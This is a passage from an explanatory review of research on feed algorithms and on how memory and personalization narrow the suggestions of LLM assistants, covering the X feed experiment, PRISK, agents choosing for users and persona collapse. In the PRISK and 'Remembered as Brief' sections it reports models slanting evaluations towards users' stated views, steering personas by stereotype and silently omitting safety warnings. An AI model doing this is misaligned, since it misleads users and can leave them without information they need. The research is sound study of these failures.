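The best evidence that a feed algorithm can change opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did this without the company's help.

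About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on for them and off for the rest. The Facebook experiments could only test switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
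| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column were. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts would stay in their feeds after they returned to chronological order. This would also explain why switching off Facebook's ranking had no detectable effect.

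The explanation is plausible but not certain, because users had picked their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the pattern, but the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

The X experiment found a combined effect on political opinions of 0.12 standard deviations, the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the X experiment also found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarization. The opinions that shifted were about current events, on which people's views are probably less settled.

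The X result, though, probably does not support the filter-bubble argument. A filter bubble would show Democrats fewer conservative posts, but X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts in their feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. It also raised the share for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side, which is closer to what Pariser described, but most of the shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents.

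Gauthier and colleagues mention another independent experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down the feed. This did change affective polarization. The extension sorted posts by hostility, not by whether the reader agreed with them, so a feed's tone may affect how people feel about their opponents more than its range of political views does.

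In a 2018 experiment that the same paper cites, people who left Facebook altogether also became less polarized. But leaving removes the arguments, the friends and the time spent on the site along with the algorithm, so the experiment can't show which of these changes reduced polarization.

### Who is affected, and by what

The evidence that narrowing changes beliefs is strongest for moderates who read news that a recommender has matched to their politics. On YouTube, recommendations were mildest relative to users' own choices among heavy partisans, the group that has received most of the public attention. A few months of a somewhat broader feed did not detectably change the political attitudes of the average user of a large platform.

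All of these experiments change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's the same, which creates a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't fix. If ranking by engagement has led politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, both groups see those posts, so comparing the groups can't detect the effect. The live tests of exploration had the same problem until researchers divided up the videos as well as the viewers.

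The studies also measured almost entirely political outcomes, although politics is a small part of what people see. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median American's Facebook feed in 2020, and news made up 6.7%. Apart from the MovieLens study, none of this work measured whether people discovered fewer films, hobbies or places to go. If someone's feed had stopped showing them new music or suitable jobs, the election experiments would not have detected it.

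## What counts as an item, a list and a surprise in a conversation

Researchers could measure what feeds showed people because every video, article or post has its own entry in a service's records. Ruth's assistant gives her a few paragraphs instead. Before researchers can judge how varied those paragraphs are, they have to decide what to count, what to compare it with, and how to tell whether she liked it. Researchers who decide differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

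### ChatGPT as an ordinary recommender

The old measures apply directly if researchers make the assistant behave like a recommender. Di Palma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of books, music or films that a user liked, told each model to act as a recommender system, and asked for only the names of 50 recommendations. Software matched the names to the catalogue of a public dataset. The researchers then scored the top ten against items they had held back from the user's history.

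The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate conventional recommender for each catalogue. Popularity is the average number of recorded interactions per recommended item.

| Catalogue and system | Accuracy (nDCG) | Catalogue coverage | Novelty | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, GPT-4 | 0.09 | 45% | 0.04 | 40 |
| Books, conventional | 0.05 | 68% | 0.02 | 7 |
| Music, GPT-4 | 0.28 | 63% | 0.19 | 102 |
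| Music, conventional | 0.31 | 55% | 0.21 | 153 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 0.18 | 30% | 0.15 | 96 |
| Films, conventional | 0.28 | 40% | 0.24 | 100 |

GPT-4 recommended fairly popular items, though far less popular than those from a system that only suggests the most popular ones. Its high novelty score for books may partly reflect accuracy, because the score is weighted by relevance. Random book recommendations, for example, were the most obscure but got the lowest novelty score.

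GPT-4 also did well for users with at most ten recorded interactions, but some of that evidence is limited. The published film results are consistent with a group of only 13 people, for whom GPT-4 found five of the films held back for testing and the best conventional system found three. GPT-4 may also have seen the test data in training. Di Palma and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of a related MovieLens dataset, although films were its weakest category in their own tests.

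To get these scores, the researchers had to remove most of what distinguishes an assistant from a recommender. They asked for names without reasons and discarded suggestions from outside the catalogue, including 2,740 books. Those books all ranked below 23rd, so discarding them did not change the top-ten scores, but a recommender limited to the catalogue could not have suggested them.

### Options, claims and whole answers

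In ordinary prose, an item can be an option, meaning something the user could choose to do. The number of options measures how much choice Ruth got. A second language model usually picks the options out of the text and merges different names for the same thing. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, did this for 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. Two people checked 180 of the resulting lists and found errors in about 1%.

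Weekend plans are harder to tell apart than product names. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat two answers as the same if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. This test is sensible, but its result depends on the person. Ruth's mother may see two routes to the reservoir as the same outing, while Ruth sees them as quite different.

If Ruth asks whether cycling damages the knees, the answer doesn't give her options to choose between, so the natural item to count is a claim. Counting distinct claims shows how much different information she got. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models into 70 million claims and grouped two claims together if each implied the other. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims. This measure counts false claims as much as true ones,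 and varied claims can all support one viewpoint, as with the news articles discussed earlier.

The quickest method is to embed each whole answer and compare the embeddings. This shows how alike two texts are overall, but it is a poor guide to whether they say the same thing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with whole-answer embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matched individual sentences. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

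### Four kinds of list

A recommender's list is whatever appears on the screen. For an assistant, at least four collections of items could take its place.

| List | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The options in one answer | How much choice did Ruth get this time? |
| Repeated answers to the same question | What else might she have got? |
| Ruth's answers over several weeks | Does the assistant keep sending her to the same things? |
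| Many users' answers to one question | Does it send everyone to the same things? |

An assistant can score well on one of these and badly on another. If it always suggests the same five very different activities, each answer is varied but repeated answers are identical. If it suggests one activity at a time and picks a new one each time, repeated answers vary a lot, but Ruth sees only one of them.

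As in the earlier film-service example, variety for each user and variety across users can move in opposite directions. Without memory, Ruth and Omar might both get the same five suggestions: a walk, a market, a museum, a film and a pottery class. With memory, Ruth gets five suggestions about cycling and food, and Omar gets five films. Each sees less variety, but together they see ten options instead of five.

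Answers over several weeks come closest to what people fear about filter bubbles, but they are the hardest to study because Ruth's questions, the weather and her memory file all change. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so their experiment can't show whether an assistant's answers narrow further as it stores more.

### Replacing the catalogue

Measuring coverage requires a catalogue of the possible options, and none exists for questions such as how to spend a weekend. One substitute is to pool the options from many answers to the same question, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. The pool leaves out anything the models never suggest, so it can't show which options they all miss.

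An outside source avoids that problem. Wright and colleagues compared the models with up to 40 Google results per topic and found that the web pages contained at least 18.7% more distinct claims, in effective number, than the most varied system, GPT-5. Samples of equal size would understate such differences, because a thousand claims may include everything a repetitive model would produce but miss many of a varied source's rarer claims. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, then cut the samples to comparable completeness.

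Popularity-based novelty also needs a substitute for popularity counts, because nobody records how many people have spent a Saturday at the reservoir. A researcher could use how often an option appears in answers given without memory. A museum that appears in 80 of 100 such answers would score 0.3 bits, and a pottery class that appears in 5 would score 4.3. This score measures how unusual a suggestion is for the model, which may have little to do with how unusual it is for people.

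### What a no-memory baseline can show

If Ruth's assistant suggests three bike rides, it may be using its memory of her, or the model may suggest bike rides to everyone. Comparing its answers with those of a no-memory baseline distinguishes the two.

One answer of each kind is not enough, because answers vary even when the question is the same. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked 200 questions 50 times on each service, for each of two countries, without logging in. They measured overlap as the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. Two answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.60, and their first items differed 32% of the time. For two five-item lists, an overlap of 0.60 means sharing almost four items.

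Their formula for comparing two services can be adapted to memory:

P = ½(s_MM + s_NN) − s_MN

Here s_MM is the average similarity between two answers with memory, s_NN between two without, and s_MN between one answer with memory and one without. If the three values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then P is 0.3. Someone who compared a single answer of each kind would see a similarity of 0.3 and might attribute the whole difference to memory, though about half is ordinary variation. P shows that memory changes the answers but not in which direction. In this example, s_MM is higher than s_NN, so the answers with memory are more repetitive.

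Tan and colleagues tested five memory systems with six language models against a no-memory baseline. They took preferences from real conversations and asked about the same category in a different situation. For instance, if a user preferred Python for one kind of program, the question might be about choosing a language for another kind. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten answers per condition and counted how many were usefully different.

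Memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25.0% on average and their entropy by 34.1%. With memory, all ten answers were essentially the same for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% without it. The researchers kept only questions that had produced varied answers in a trial, so the questions were not typical.

They also used a second baseline, which put the user's entire conversation history in the prompt. On average, it gave about as many distinct answers as having no memory. So the narrowing seems to depend less on whether the model has the information than on how the system condenses and selects it. But the full history also contained up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated chat, which may have weakened the preference's effect.

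A no-memory baseline can't show whether a change is an improvement. Tan and colleagues leave open whether using the stored preference was appropriate for particular questions. The baseline isn't neutral, since a model without memory still makes some suggestions more often than others, and Ruth's wording or location may reveal something about her. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching between Germany and the United States made little difference on average but changed the answers noticeably for about one question in six.

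Laboratory results may also not apply to the product people use, because researchers often reach models through an API, the interface for software developers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to apps and APIs at almost the same moment. On average, the websites displayed by the two versions overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. A test of ChatGPT's own memory should therefore use the app.

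### Two answers for Ruth

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for five things to do at the weekend, once with memory and once without. Her profile records only that she is vegetarian and goes on long bike rides. A suggestion's distance from the profile is its distance from the closer of these two facts. All the distances below are invented.

| With memory | Distance from profile | Without memory | Distance from profile |
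|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir ride | 0.1 | Hill walk | 0.5 |
| Coast ride | 0.1 | Street-food market | 0.4 |
| Bike-repair workshop | 0.3 | Museum | 0.9 |
| Vegetarian café | 0.1 | Film | 0.9 |
| Vegetarian cooking class | 0.3 | Pottery class | 0.8 |
| **Mean novelty** | **0.18** | **Mean novelty** | **0.70** |

Diversity requires the distances between the options themselves. Five options make ten pairs. These are the distances with memory:

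| | Coast ride | Workshop | Café | Cooking class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir ride | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coast ride | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Workshop | | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Café | | | | 0.4 |

And these are the distances without memory:

| | Market | Museum | Film | Pottery class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill walk | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Market | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Museum | | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
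| Film | | | | 0.8 |

The distances add up to 6.0 with memory and 8.0 without, so the means are 0.60 and 0.80. The answer without memory is more diverse and much more novel. But if Ruth would happily do four of the five things suggested with memory and only two of the five suggested without it, the answer with memory is more useful to her this weekend. If she has hurt her knee, the two rides are no use to her.

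Serendipity depends even more on the choice of comparison. The formula from Ge and colleagues counts a suggestion as unexpected if a primitive recommender would not have made it. If the no-memory answer serves as the primitive recommender, all five suggestions with memory are unexpected, including a bike ride for someone who cycles most weeks. The profile is a better approximation of what Ruth expects. If anything within 0.3 of the profile counts as expected, none of the suggestions with memory is unexpected, and all five without memory are. But the profile has the same gap as the app's records. Ruth may visit the museum every month, and she may never have heard of the coast route.

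### Length, temperature and stock phrases

Longer answers tend to name more options, so counting options tends to favor them. If the answer without memory had stopped after the museum, it would have offered three options instead of five, but its mean distance would still be 0.80.

Text length also affects measures based on wording. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that most give higher scores to short texts, while one used for stories gives higher scores to long texts. It proposes ranking each text only against others of the same length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. The number of answers can also affect scores. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 50 model answers with about three human ones. It averages over pairs because the share of distinct phrases in a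 pool shrinks as the pool grows.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses a word other than the most likely one. Tan and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2.0 for one model. At the lowest settings, the answers varied little with or without memory, so a test at those settings could easily have missed the effect of memory. Raising the temperature above 1.0 added little variety to the answers with memory, and they remained less varied than the answers without it. In Yao's experiments with opinions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect. To compare the two kinds of answer fairly, researchers need to use the same temperature for both and report it.

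Stock phrases can make different suggestions look alike. An assistant with memory might begin every suggestion with "since you cycle". As a simplified model, treat the embeddings of two unrelated suggestions, a and b, as arrows of length 1 at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Then add the same arrow, s, to both for the shared phrase, also of length 1 and at right angles to each:

cos(a + s, b + s) = 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

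The suggestions are as different as before, but their measured distance has halved. Real embedding models don't simply add phrases together, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They compared people's judgments of 80 pairs of correct maths solutions with two standard distance measures. Both measures were much worse at recognizing different methods when solutions to a problem shared a lot of wording. Rewording caused the opposite error, and could make the measured distance between two versions of the same method larger than that between two different methods.

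A different embedding may help, since Su and colleagues found that one designed for style could not detect differences in meaning. Extracting the options before comparing them is safer because it removes "since you cycle", but it also removes the reasons, which may affect what the user chooses.

In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations on 100 people. Each person got 12 film recommendations, half from genres they liked and half from other genres, and the list did not change during the conversation. Some people heard about the films from one chatbot similar to themselves, and others from three that each resembled them in only one respect. The second group perceived the recommendations as more novel. A measure based only on the list would not have shown this difference.

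### What could stand in for a click

Unlike the events app, an assistant has no record of what Ruth accepted or ignored. She may follow its plan without telling it, and she didn't reject the options it never mentioned. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons help little, because only 1–3% of users give such feedback, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026).

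If Ruth asks how far away the reservoir is, she may be interested in going, or the assistant may have left out something she needed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Later messages often contained negative feedback, which included rephrased requests and requests for missing information. Praise was rare, and some of it came from people who had got the model to answer inappropriate requests. When GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into positive, negative or no feedback, it agreed with human labellers only 55% of the time.

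Many messages don't show how the user reacted. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' prompts, has a "cannot judge" label for users who move on to a new task. Follow-up questions in experiments can also reveal very little. Zhou and colleagues required at least five exchanges before people could rate the films, so the length of a conversation in their study could not show enthusiasm.

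Adoption, meaning that the user does what the assistant suggested, is closer to what matters. But Ruth might have ridden to the reservoir anyway, and then the assistant gets credit for her existing habit. Measuring adoption therefore favours suggestions based on memory, which she was already likely to follow. The assistant also usually can't observe what she did. Zhou and colleagues let people add films to a watchlist, which records what they intend to watch, not whether they watched or enjoyed it.

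Whether a user returns to a topic later is also an ambiguous measure of a suggestion's success. If Ruth asks about pottery again a month after her first class, she may have enjoyed it, or she may want a better teacher. If she loved it and joined a weekly group, she may never need to ask again, and the assistant's successful suggestion would look like one she ignored.

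## Preference narrowing: useful options that disappear

Preference narrowing occurs when an assistant leaves useful options out of an answer because of information it has about the user. The user can't detect this by reading the answer, because nothing in a list of five good suggestions shows that a sixth is missing. Researchers therefore have to work out separately what a fuller answer would have contained.

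### Justified and unjustified exclusion

An assistant is justified in excluding an option when a stored fact makes that option useless or harmful to this user for this question. If Ruth asks where to eat, the assistant has a good reason to leave out a steakhouse, because she can't eat most of what it serves. But her cycling is no reason to leave out pottery when she asks for a new hobby, because it doesn't make pottery any less suitable for her.

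The same fact can justify excluding an option one evening but not the next. The steakhouse becomes useful if Ruth is booking her father's birthday dinner.

Assistants can also exclude too few options. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants described an assistant that ignored a physical constraint they had stated, usually by assuming a non-disabled body. An assistant that never used its memory would avoid preference narrowing but make this mistake constantly.

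Facts about who someone is are harder to use well than facts about what they want. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning volunteer work with an organization that mainly serves Black communities. In both cases, the chatbots recommended places with more people of the user's race. The effect was weaker for hints, but those users had not asked the chatbot to consider their race.

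Even users who volunteered their race lost options. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black population, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. These models are old, but the result shows that users who want personalization can still get too narrow an answer.

### How PRISK counts missing options

PRISK, the 2026 test in which Wang and colleagues pool answers to stand in for a catalogue, measures these losses directly. It works in four steps:

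1. The researchers paired 50 personas, or descriptions of users, with 100 open-ended advice questions. Each persona has ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference.
2. A language model extracted the options from all the answers to a question and merged the duplicates, which left about 20 options per question.
3. A model labelled each option as useful or not useful for each persona. Its instructions warned against being too strict. Consulting, for instance, was still reasonable for someone with a physical illness, but a career as a research scientist was impractical for someone who had dropped out of high school.
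4. The researchers sampled each answer 20 times and checked which of the useful options it contained.

They did this under four conditions, giving the model the question alone, with the user's profile, with passages retrieved from past conversations, or with both. The past conversations were invented and touched on related subjects without helping to answer the question.

Let V be the pool of options for a question, A those useful to this user, and C the options the answer names. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of options in it.

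Coverage rate = |C| / |V|

Useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

Relative coverage = |C with personal information| / |C without it|

Suppose the pool for Ruth's question has 20 options and 12 of them would be useful to her.

| | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Options named | 14 | 6 |
| Useful options named | 10 | 5 |
| Coverage rate | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Useful-item recall | 0.83 | 0.42 |
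| Useful share of the options named | 71% | 83% |

Relative coverage is 6/14, or 0.43. The last row, which is not one of PRISK's measures, shows why Ruth might prefer the answer with the profile. A larger share of its suggestions suit her, even though it contains half as many useful ones.

A fourth measure, the attribute exclusion rate, shows whether a useful option is missing more often for one group of users than for everyone else. For each group, it is the share of people for whom the option was useful but absent, minus the same share among everyone else. Suppose consulting would be useful to all 50 personas. If it is missing for 6 of the 10 in poor health and 8 of the other 40, the attribute exclusion rate for those in poor health is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

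This measure depends heavily on the labels in the third step. If the labelling model also treated consulting as unsuitable for people in poor health, it would label the option as not useful to them, and the measure would count the omission as justified.

### Results by model

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives useful-item recall, in percent, for nine of them and the average for all 13.

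| Model | Question alone | With profile | With retrieved passages | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.1 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 36.6 |
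| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| **Average of all 13** | **81.3** | **43.5** | **55.0** | **39.6** |

With a profile, every model lost at least 27 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 lost 53. Retrieved passages usually caused smaller losses, and adding them to the profile made the average only slightly worse. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that narrowing depends on how a memory system condenses the information it stores. A short profile is already condensed, and the model receives it with every question.

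On two questions the researchers examined closely, 33 of 40 personalized answers named fewer options than the answer without a profile. A teenage musician persona got only 13% as many options.

One of those questions was about common kinds of side income. Models steered personas aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts and freelance photography. They tended not to suggest consulting to personas in poor physical health. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) describes a similar pattern in financial advice. Men often got suggestions for learning about investment, such as courses on mutual funds and stocks, while women more often got suggestions for basic financial literacy.

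The evidence for the side-income pattern is weak because it comes from one question with 42 options. At the 0.05 significance level the researchers used, testing 42 options could produce about two false positives for each attribute. Attributes are also correlated. For example, a 20-year-old persona is more likely to be a student, so the test can't show whether the model responded to age or student status.

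### Asking the model to reflect first

PRISK covers two other risks. One is irrelevant personalization, which means using personal details that don't help answer the question. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that GDP measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant details, adding a profile lowered the average score from 99.9 to 50.9.

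The third risk, sycophantic bias, includes slanting an evaluation towards the user's stated preference. Adding a profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for resisting this from 55.1 to 0.9. To test whether the preference itself caused the slant, the researchers reversed it in the profile, for example from one school of philosophy to its rival. After this change, 94.8% of the responses took the opposite side.

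As a simple remedy, the researchers then had five models with both a profile and retrieved passages reason, before answering, about whether they needed the personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalization rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its useful-item recall rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Across the five models, recall improved by 5.5 to 14.2 points and stayed far below its level without personal information. A model can easily remove a remark about the police, but the profile probably also affects which options it considers, and removing text can't bring back a missing option.

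### How large is the loss?

The loss may be smaller than the paper's main results suggest. Wang and colleagues also fitted a regression to 800 records, covering 200 question-persona pairs under all four conditions, and estimated that a profile changed recall by −0.055. If recall runs from 0 to 1, that is a fall of 5.5 points, compared with an average fall of 37.8 points in the main results.

The mismatch seems specific to recall, since the two analyses agree much better on irrelevant personalization. The estimated effect there was −2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to a fall of 51 points out of 100, and the main results show a fall of 49.

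The paper's figures also conflict for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose recall with a profile and three retrieved passages was 62.5% in a check on the number of passages but 30.6% in the main results. The paper includes ten examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering five personas and two questions. For one question, all 13 options in the pool were useful to every persona. Answers to it named an average of 7.0 options without a profile and 4.6 with one, so recall fell from 54% to 35%.

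The paper is unclear about whether some of these figures combine the 20 samples of each answer while others use single answers. It also gives the temperature for these answers as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. All the comparisons with and without a profile show a loss, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The labels add more uncertainty. Six people checked the useful options for 34 records and agreed with the model 84% of the time on average, with individual rates from 71% to 97%. They were judging what would help an invented person, so real users might reject many of the "useful" options or want some that the model ruled out.

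People also rated how useful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the advice questions averaged 4.6 without personal information and 4.3 with both a profile and retrieved passages, a small drop given that half the useful options had disappeared. In the test of irrelevant personalization, the average rose from 3.1 to 3.6.

These ratings could mean that the lost options hardly matter, since someone looking for one way to earn extra money may be satisfied with five good ideas. Or the raters may not have noticed what was missing. Perceived usefulness is also a poor guide to personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days, and changes in how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalized.

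### When a preference for short answers removes a warning

An omission matters more when the missing item is a warning. For *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) used language models to help write tests based on 100 everyday decisions. Each test has two or three critical points that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide.

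Cahyono added a single line to the assistant's memory: "Prefers short, simple answers". The table shows the share of answers that left out at least one critical point.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers with omissions gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who asks for brevity has agreed to lose some detail, but presumably not a warning about a deadly gas. Short answers can still include the warning. A 23-word answer from Gemini advised keeping the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

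Across several kinds of stored information about the user, Cahyono found that answers missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often with the information than without it. The difference was only 3 points between answers of equal length, so most of the effect came from length. PRISK's recall scores may partly reflect length in the same way, because an answer that spends more words on each option has room for fewer options.

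The models sometimes left out information without being asked to. In an unrelated chat, a user said that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually recorded this, and four of the five later missed critical points more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of that rise came from having had an earlier chat at all. Only DeepSeek showed a clear increase compared with the same chat without the remark.

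The preference for short answers could also reduce a choice to one option. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to travel to Edinburgh by train or plane with two young children. When the preference was in memory, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The models almost never did this without the preference.

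Cahyono had more success than PRISK with a remedy that kept the profile out of the first step. The model first listed the essential points using only the question and the relevant facts, then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. In a harder test, where the user was also anxious and asked for simplicity, this reduced DeepSeek's rate of missing a critical point from 47% to 19%.

None of this shows that people made worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23%. But GPT-6 Luna could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, and someone who had never used a generator might not be able to.

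### Agents that choose for people

Someone who asks an assistant for ideas can still think of others, but that safeguard disappears when an agent, an AI system that acts for the user, makes the choice. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects two properties of people's choices. Distinctiveness is how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, measured by the unpopularity of the chosen items. Diversity is how much one person's choices differ from one another.

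In the first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 Americans. Each person already followed both pages in a pair, so either choice was something they liked. A generic agent received no information about the person. A personalized one received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline picked one page from each pair at random.

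Both agents chose more popular pages than the baseline did, with distinctiveness falling by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. The personalized agent reduced diversity across topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. All of these effects are fairly small.

In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person. The table compares the agents' choices with the people's own, in standard deviations.

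| Agent | Distinctiveness | Diversity of topics | Diversity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalized, from a summary of ChatGPT history | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent gave people varied selections of very popular items. The personalized agent chose items that were less popular but more alike in content than those people chose for themselves. So neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, whereas the personalized agent on Facebook had reduced both.

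Both kinds of agent produced less variety when they chose one item at a time. Matz and colleagues also tested a personalized agent that knew which items the person had already picked from the same catalogue. Its topic diversity was almost the same as in the person's own selection when it chose all its items together, but about 1.3 standard deviations lower when it chose them one at a time and added each choice to the record before making the next. This resembles the recommender's feedback loop, except that the agent reinforced its own choices before the user responded. Feedback explains only part of the drop, because topic diversity also fell by about 0.9 standard deviations when the generic agent, which kept no such record, chose one item at a time.

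Most personalized agents also failed to match how adventurous people were. People whose own selections were unusually varied were generally no more likely than others to get a varied selection from the agent.

### Many profiles, few patterns

Research on persona collapse suggests that an agent can know a lot about each user and still treat many of them alike. In persona collapse, a model receives descriptions of many different people but behaves in only a few similar ways.

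Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models play 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and answer a personality questionnaire with 44 items. They treated each set of answers as a point in space and compared the points with those of 2,058 real people. They measured three properties:

- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby. It ranged from 6% to 80%.
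- Uniformity is how evenly the personas spread out. In seven of the eight models, they bunched together more than people did.
- Complexity is roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for the same seven models.

The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, had complex, evenly spread personas but the lowest coverage, because most of its answers were unlike any real person's. Adding more personas barely helped any model.

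The models that followed the persona descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them. Every model with a fidelity score above 0.9 separated personas described as high and low on a trait by an average of more than six standard deviations, and psychologists already call a difference of two "huge". Although the models had all 26 attributes, they relied on the most obvious ones. When the personas introduced themselves, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class.

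More detail can make personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal representations of different personas. Adding education, decision style and background to age and gender reduced the average distance between personas by about 60% in one large model. Personas with only an age and a gender also predicted real user behaviour correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed, automatically generated customer profiles.

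In both studies, the models imitated people instead of advising them, and Xiao and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An assistant that gives two users the same personality when imitating them might still recommend different films to them. But if it relies on the same few attributes when it gives advice, each user could get a narrow range of personalized answers, and those answers could be similar across users.

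Suppose 100 users ask what to do this weekend. Without memory, they all get the same 14 options. With memory, the assistant in effect sorts them into cyclists, film fans, parents and students. It suggests a walk, a market and a museum to everyone, then adds two options for each group.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Options each user sees | 14 | 5 |
| Options seen by anyone | 14 | 11 |
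| Different lists among 100 users | 1 | 4 |

Each user now sees fewer options, and so does the group as a whole. Ruth gets the same list as every other cyclist, including those who share none of her other interests. Yet a researcher who compared only Ruth and Omar, a film fan, would find that personalization had made the answers they get more different, because they used to get identical lists.

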